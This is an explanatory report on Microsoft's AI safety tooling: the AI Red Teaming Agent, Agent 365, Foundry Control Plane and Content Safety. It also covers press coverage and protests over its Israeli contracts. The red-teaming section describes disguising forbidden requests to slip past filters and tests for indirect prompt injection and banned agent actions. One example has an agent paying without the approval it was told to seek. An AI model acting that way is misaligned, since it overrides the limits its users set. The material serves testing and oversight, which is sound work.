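Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Specialists do it well but slowly, so Microsoft automated part of the work. Briefly's extract includes the AI Red Teaming Agent among the tools introduced at Build 2025, but the agent's preview had begun on 4 April, more than six weeks earlier. The unnamed speaker at Build said that "turning our safety evaluation system into an agent" made testing easier and gave developers immediate feedback they could act on.

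Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes a scan in three stages. A language model trained for the purpose sends hostile prompts to the application, using methods from PyRIT, an open-source toolkit by Microsoft's own red team. Many of these methods disguise a forbidden request so that a filter will not recognise it. A safety evaluator then judges whether each attempt succeeded. Finally, the software produces a scorecard, broken down by type of harm and by the complexity of the attack. The main measure is the attack success rate:

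attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If 8 of 100 attempts succeed, the rate is 8%. This rate does not cover attacks that the tool did not try, and it depends heavily on the mix of those it did. Suppose 80 of the attempts were attacks that are easy to block, of which 2 succeeded, and 20 were hard to block, of which 6 succeeded. A second scan with 20 easy and 80 hard attacks, succeeding at the same rates, would give a rate of 24.5%, even though the application was just as safe. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would give an 81% chance of at least one success.

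The first version's recommended attacks also had to succeed in a single message, whereas a patient attacker can work up to a request over a conversation. Microsoft advised customers to have human experts analyse whatever the tool found. Few companies were automating even simpler tests at the time. In a survey Microsoft cited, 54% of businesses evaluated generative AI by hand, and 26% had started to automate evaluation or already automated it consistently.

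On 25 November 2025, a week after Ignite opened, Microsoft (2025) extended the tool to agents. The new tests cover four risks:

| Risk | How the test works | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking sensitive data | Mock company systems hold invented records, and prompts try to extract them | The output contains data in a sensitive format, such as an account number |
| Prohibited actions | Prompts push the agent towards actions that the customer has banned or reserved for human approval | The agent's reply or use of a tool breaks the policy |
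| Straying from the task | Prompts target the agent's goal, its rules or its procedure | The agent fails a pass-or-fail check |
| Indirect prompt injection | A harmless request leads the agent to a document with planted instructions | The agent carries out the instructions |

An agent can pass the part of the task test that covers the goal but fail the part that covers procedure. For example, an agent told to book a flight for under $400 through the company's travel site, and to ask before paying, might find one for $380 and pay without asking.

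The test for prohibited actions depends on people more than the other tests do. The software drafts a list of forbidden and risky actions, but a person must confirm it before the run, because only the customer knows which actions its agents may take. The data-leak test produces false alarms because it counts an account number as a leak even if the model made the number up. It may also miss a secret that the agent reveals in ordinary prose.

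Microsoft offered two endorsements as evidence that the tool works. Accenture, a consultancy, said in April that it was "looking into" the tool. In November a vice president at Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, said the tool helped the company find security risks before they became costly. Neither company said how many faults it had found or compared the tool's results with those of human testers.

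### Agent 365 and Foundry Control Plane

By Ignite 2025, Microsoft was selling tools for supervising large numbers of agents. Microsoft's *From idea to deployment* (2025) cites a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, from research the company sponsored, and warns that most organisations have no way to observe or govern theirs. To address this, Microsoft offered Agent 365 for IT departments and Foundry Control Plane for the people who build and run agents.

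| | Agent 365 | Foundry Control Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those built with Microsoft's, open-source or other companies' tools | Those deployed in Microsoft's cloud |
| What it records | Which agents an organisation has, with information from Microsoft's security products | Test results, live performance and traces of an agent's steps |
| What it can stop | Access to systems and data that an agent has no permission to use | Content that violates the agent's guardrails |

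The boundary between Foundry Control Plane and Agent 365 is unclear. Microsoft lists Foundry Control Plane as one of the security tools included in Agent 365, while SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as an extension of Agent 365. The guardrails in Foundry Control Plane were the former content filters, extended to agents (Microsoft, 2025). Foundry Control Plane was in preview, and Microsoft planned to fully release some of its evaluation features after the conference.

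The executives Microsoft named as keynote speakers were Judson Althoff, Scott Guthrie, Charles Lamanna, Asha Sharma and Ryan Roslansky; Bird was not among them. Microsoft's guide to the event does not name the presenters of BRK205, the session on Foundry Control Plane. Microsoft said Bird's own session, BRK1706, would cover "enterprise-grade security, observability, and control". She or one of her co-speakers may well have shown Foundry Control Plane there, but nothing confirms it, and nothing connects her with the presentation of Agent 365.

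A convincing test of either product would plant known faults in a group of agents, then count how many of them the product caught and how many legitimate actions it blocked. Microsoft's announcement contains no such test. In a trade-press analysis, *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, Devlin (2025) welcomed the company's attention to governance but found "gaps" between "promise and proof".

Microsoft kept both Agent 365 and Foundry Control Plane in 2026. In January, Microsoft (2026) promised that Agent 365 would provide a view of "every AI agent" in an organisation. That promise is hard to keep because employees can run agents on personal accounts that the IT department doesn't know about. Foundry Control Plane still had its own product page in mid-2026.

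At Build 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that "written policies do not translate into working runtime controls" and that developers had scattered their controls across prompts, code and other software (Microsoft, 2026). It announced two open-source projects in response, probably ASSERT and Agent Control Specification, the two from Bird's team. The projects are meant to let developers test an agent against their own policies and place controls where it can fail, whichever company's tools they used to build it.

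## How the press reported the talks, and the protest of 2025

Microsoft published few figures on how well its safety tools worked, and reporters seldom checked independently. They mostly repeated Microsoft's own descriptions. The only one of Bird's sessions that several outlets covered, at Build 2025, made news because protesters interrupted it.

### Content Safety in the news, 2023

In TechCrunch's report on the launch of Azure AI Content Safety, Bird said that the service already powered Bing's chatbot and that Microsoft was "now launching it as a product that third-party customers can use". The Blaze, a conservative outlet, repeated the quotation in *Microsoft launches AI to moderate 'harmful content' and 'inappropriate' speech and images*, which it based largely on TechCrunch's reporting. The Blaze's article does not make clear whether Bird made the remark on stage. Website Planet's *Microsoft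 Introduces Azure AI Content Safety* also traced the service to Microsoft's own chatbots and credited Bird with introducing it at Build.

Of six other 2023 articles on Azure AI Content Safety, at least two named Bird. The trade press was more interested in the product. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2023* (2023) ranked the preview among the biggest Azure announcements of the conference, alongside the data platform Microsoft Fabric. BetaNews' *Microsoft launches Azure AI Content Safety to filter harmful content* (2023) covered the full release in October and listed profanity among the content the service could filter, although swearing is not one of its four categories of harm. Visual Studio Magazine's *'Azure AI Content Safety' Service Targets Developer Online Environments* (2023) explained that "safety" here had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

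TechCrunch did raise a doubt. According to The Blaze, it recalled that in February 2023 Bing's chatbot had written a realistic paragraph about Pfizer in the voice of a vaccine sceptic, and that users could get it to produce hateful rhetoric "in the style of Hitler". Bird's remark makes these failures relevant to the service. If the service was the system that protected Bing, Bing's record was the best public evidence of how it would perform for other customers. The Hitler example is more damaging, because hate is one of the four categories and the filter was supposed to check answers as well as prompts. But Microsoft had since had three months to improve the system, and two examples cannot show how often it failed.

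The Blaze also reported that the service scored content from 0 to 100, but Microsoft's scale stopped at 6. This would mislead anyone trying to interpret a score, because a 4 looks almost harmless out of 100, but the default filter in Azure OpenAI Service blocks a message with that score. A 100-point scale also implies that the software can measure the difference between a 61 and a 62. It is unclear where the 100-point figure came from. The Blaze gave the text price as $0.65 per 1,000 records, while Microsoft's *Book of News* listed it as $0.75. The Blaze also listed seven languages, while Microsoft officially supported eight.

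A Microsoft spokesperson had told TechCrunch that the new models provided "clear and understandable explanations" of why they had flagged something. The Blaze did not question this claim, although the output in Microsoft's launch post was just a category and a number. A moderator who sees "violence: 4" knows which rule a post broke, but not which words broke it or why they scored 4 rather than 2.

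### The charge of censorship

On the day of the launch, the entertainment site Bounding Into Comics (2023) complained that AI had become a tool for suppressing communication. It quoted Microsoft's promotional material about using the service to monitor avatars, usernames, images and chat. The Blaze was more restrained. It put "harmful" and "inappropriate" in quotation marks, asked Microsoft for comment without success and printed the company's defence at some length. It also invited readers to "bypass the censors" by signing up for its newsletters.

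The objection is serious. A games company that buys the filter also adopts Microsoft's judgment of where abuse begins. If hundreds of companies buy it, Microsoft's guidelines will govern what people can write on hundreds of sites, and most of those people will never have heard of the guidelines. Mistakes also add up at that scale. On a platform with a million harmless messages a day, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.5% of them would remove 5,000 a day.

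Microsoft's main reply was that the customer sets the rules, as Bird said in the company's article *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*. The article also describes Shell E, a platform that Shell's staff use to build applications with language models. Employers that filter work tools and schools that filter homework chatbots are hardly suppressing public debate.

Asked whether the software might misread gaming terms such as "attacking", the spokesperson said that linguists and fairness experts had written guidelines that accounted for culture, language and context, and that the company had trained the models on them. The spokesperson conceded that "AI will always make some mistakes" and recommended human review where errors had to be close to zero.

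The reply about customer control is incomplete. In 2023 customers could choose the threshold at which the filter acted, but Microsoft's guidelines determined whether an insult scored 2 or 4. Microsoft first promised custom categories at Build 2024. Human review costs money, so the platforms with the most messages have the strongest reason to skip it.

The Pfizer paragraph, however, is poor evidence that this product censors speech. An argument against a vaccine normally falls under none of the service's four categories, so the service would probably have allowed it. A political dispute is much more likely over the hate category, where people disagree about whether a remark attacks a group or criticises its beliefs.

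Microsoft also made a claim that reporters could have checked. Its *Public Preview* (2023), the notice that opened the service to customers, promised that unlike most existing products, the service could handle "nuance and context", which would reduce false positives. Reporters could have run a few hundred sentences of gaming slang, satire and heated political argument through the preview and compared the results with people's ratings. That would have given both sides evidence to argue from.

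### Ignite and the coverage of 2024

The most sceptical product coverage of the period came in September 2024, between conferences, when Microsoft introduced a feature to correct unsupported answers. Techeconomy put experts' doubts in its headline, and The Decoder reported Microsoft's own caveat. VentureBeat interviewed Bird about that month's announcements.

The press reported less on Bird's appearances at the 2024 conferences. CRN covered her remarks at Build about Microsoft's resellers, who are CRN's readers. TechRadar listed her breakout session in its preview of Ignite's AI sessions, but no press account of what she said there has been found. The fullest published versions of her views on testing that year were Ray's feature on Microsoft's news site and a podcast episode that Microsoft sponsored, so neither interviewer was very independent of the company.

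At Ignite 2025, too, SiliconANGLE and Devlin wrote about Microsoft's tools for governing agents, but no press report of Bird's session is known.

### The interrupted session at Build 2025

The protest at Build 2025 was part of a campaign already several months old. In February 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of AI and cloud services from American companies, and Gizmodo put the value of Microsoft's contract at $133 million. Biesecker (2025) reported that within about a week, Microsoft ejected five employees from a meeting with Nadella for protesting against its contracts. In April, Vaniya Agrawal, a software engineer, interrupted Nadella and his predecessors Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer at the company's 50th anniversary event.

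Protesters interrupted Build three times. On 19 May the software engineer Joe Lopez shouted at Nadella in the opening minutes of his keynote, and Microsoft fired him, according to Fortune's *Microsoft fires worker who protested company’s deal with Israeli military* (2025). The next day a Palestinian tech worker disrupted a presentation by Jay Parikh, who ran Microsoft's CoreAI division. The third interruption came during Bird's session with Neta Haiby.

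The protesters were Agrawal and Hossam Nasr, both former Microsoft employees. Nasr was an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid, a group that wants Microsoft to end its cloud contracts with the Israeli government and military and disclose all its ties to them. Microsoft had fired him after a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Gizmodo reported that the company had also fired Agrawal for protesting. In *Microsoft’s AI security chief accidentally reveals Walmart’s AI plans after protest*, The Verge's Warren added that Agrawal had given two weeks' notice before the anniversary protest and that Microsoft dismissed her shortly afterwards.

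Nasr shouted at Bird, "Sarah, you are whitewashing the crimes of Microsoft in Palestine," and asked how she dared to talk about responsible AI while Microsoft was "fueling the genocide". The livestream went silent and its camera tilted down. The session resumed after the protesters were escorted out.

Haiby then switched to Microsoft Teams by mistake while sharing her screen, and the audience saw internal messages about Walmart. A Microsoft cloud architect had written that Walmart was "ready to rock and roll" with two Microsoft products for controlling access and AI traffic. The architect also quoted a Walmart engineer's opinion that Microsoft was "WAY ahead of Google with AI security". Windows Central used this praise as its headline without mentioning the Walmart engineer, so its readers could not tell that a Microsoft employee was quoting a customer.

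The messages also raised security concerns about MyAssistant, a powerful AI tool that Walmart had built on its own data and Azure OpenAI Service. CNBC reported this detail, and *Walmart AI details leaked during Microsoft Build conference* (2025), a summary by the retail association IADS, repeats it. Bird and Haiby had come to discuss how to secure such tools.

Four reports of the incident show what readers learned:

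| Report | Bird | Subject of the talk | Protesters' case | Concerns about MyAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | Named | Security practices for AI | Nasr's words, with Microsoft's denial | Omitted |
| Gizmodo | Named | Security practices for AI | Nasr's words, the group's evidence and the limits of Microsoft's review | Omitted |
| Windows Central | Named | Omitted | Nasr's words and the group's demands | Omitted |
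| IADS | Omitted | Security practices | Omitted | Included |

All four headlines were about the leaked messages. None of the reports describes a tool Bird demonstrated or advice she gave, and none includes a reply from her to Nasr. Warren asked Microsoft about the protest and the messages, but the company did not respond before publication.

### What "responsible AI" should cover

Nasr's accusation assumes that responsible AI includes the purpose for which AI is sold. Bird's tools check what an application produces or does: whether an answer is hateful, whether the source material supports it, and whether an agent has strayed from its task. An army's application could pass all of these tests while translating phone calls the army had no right to record. Most of the calls would contain nothing for a filter to block, and an accurate translation would count as a good answer. In the protesters'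 view, selling AI for such a purpose is irresponsible however well the filters work, and talks about the filters give Microsoft a better reputation than it deserves.

Microsoft could not easily dismiss this as a change of subject, because its own terms treated customers' conduct as part of responsible AI. On 15 May, four days before Build, Microsoft (2025) publicly answered criticism of its work for Israel's defence ministry. It said its contracts required customers to follow "core responsible AI practices", such as human oversight and access controls, and prohibited uses that inflict harm.

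The charge against Bird personally is weaker, because none of the four reports contains evidence that she had any say over the contracts, and a filter that protects schoolchildren in Adelaide still protects them regardless of what Microsoft sells elsewhere. But an executive who publicly represents a company's work on responsible AI can expect questions about parts of the company she does not run.

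### Microsoft and the Israeli contracts

Microsoft said on 15 May that an internal review and an unnamed outside firm had found "no evidence" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services, including translation. It had also given the Israeli government limited emergency help after 7 October 2023 to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

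Microsoft acknowledged in the same statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies, so its finding did not cover much of what the critics were asking about. No Azure for Apartheid called the statement a "blatant lie" and cited Associated Press reporting that the military used Azure to compile information gathered through mass surveillance. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* reported that other critics were also unconvinced.

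On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had switched off specific cloud and AI services to a unit within the ministry. The digital-rights group EFF called this a positive step, and complained that Google and Amazon had not responded substantively to similar concerns.

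The decision supports part of the protesters' case, because Microsoft cut off a customer to enforce its terms four months after finding no breach of them. The decision does not establish their wider claims, since the evidence Smith described concerned storage and AI services and did not address whether the military had used Microsoft's technology to choose targets. The terms of service had banned mass surveillance all along, but Microsoft needed *The Guardian*'s reporting to know where to look. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its promise not to read customers' content.

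Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) dates the announcement to 4 June. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's findings had not changed since September and that the ministry remained a customer. The company also described its rules more narrowly than in May 2025, when it said they banned using its services "in any manner that inflicts harm". The summary mentions a ban on "certain uses", with mass surveillance as the example.

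Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, closer attention to employees who hold foreign security clearances, periodic reviews of its policies and more guidance for staff. It had also given employees a channel for reporting misuse of its technology, with the option of anonymity. These changes concern contracts and management, not the filters, tests or agent controls that Bird presented at Build and Ignite. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* objected that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and that the summary left out staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

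In August 2025, workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. A year later, its organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).
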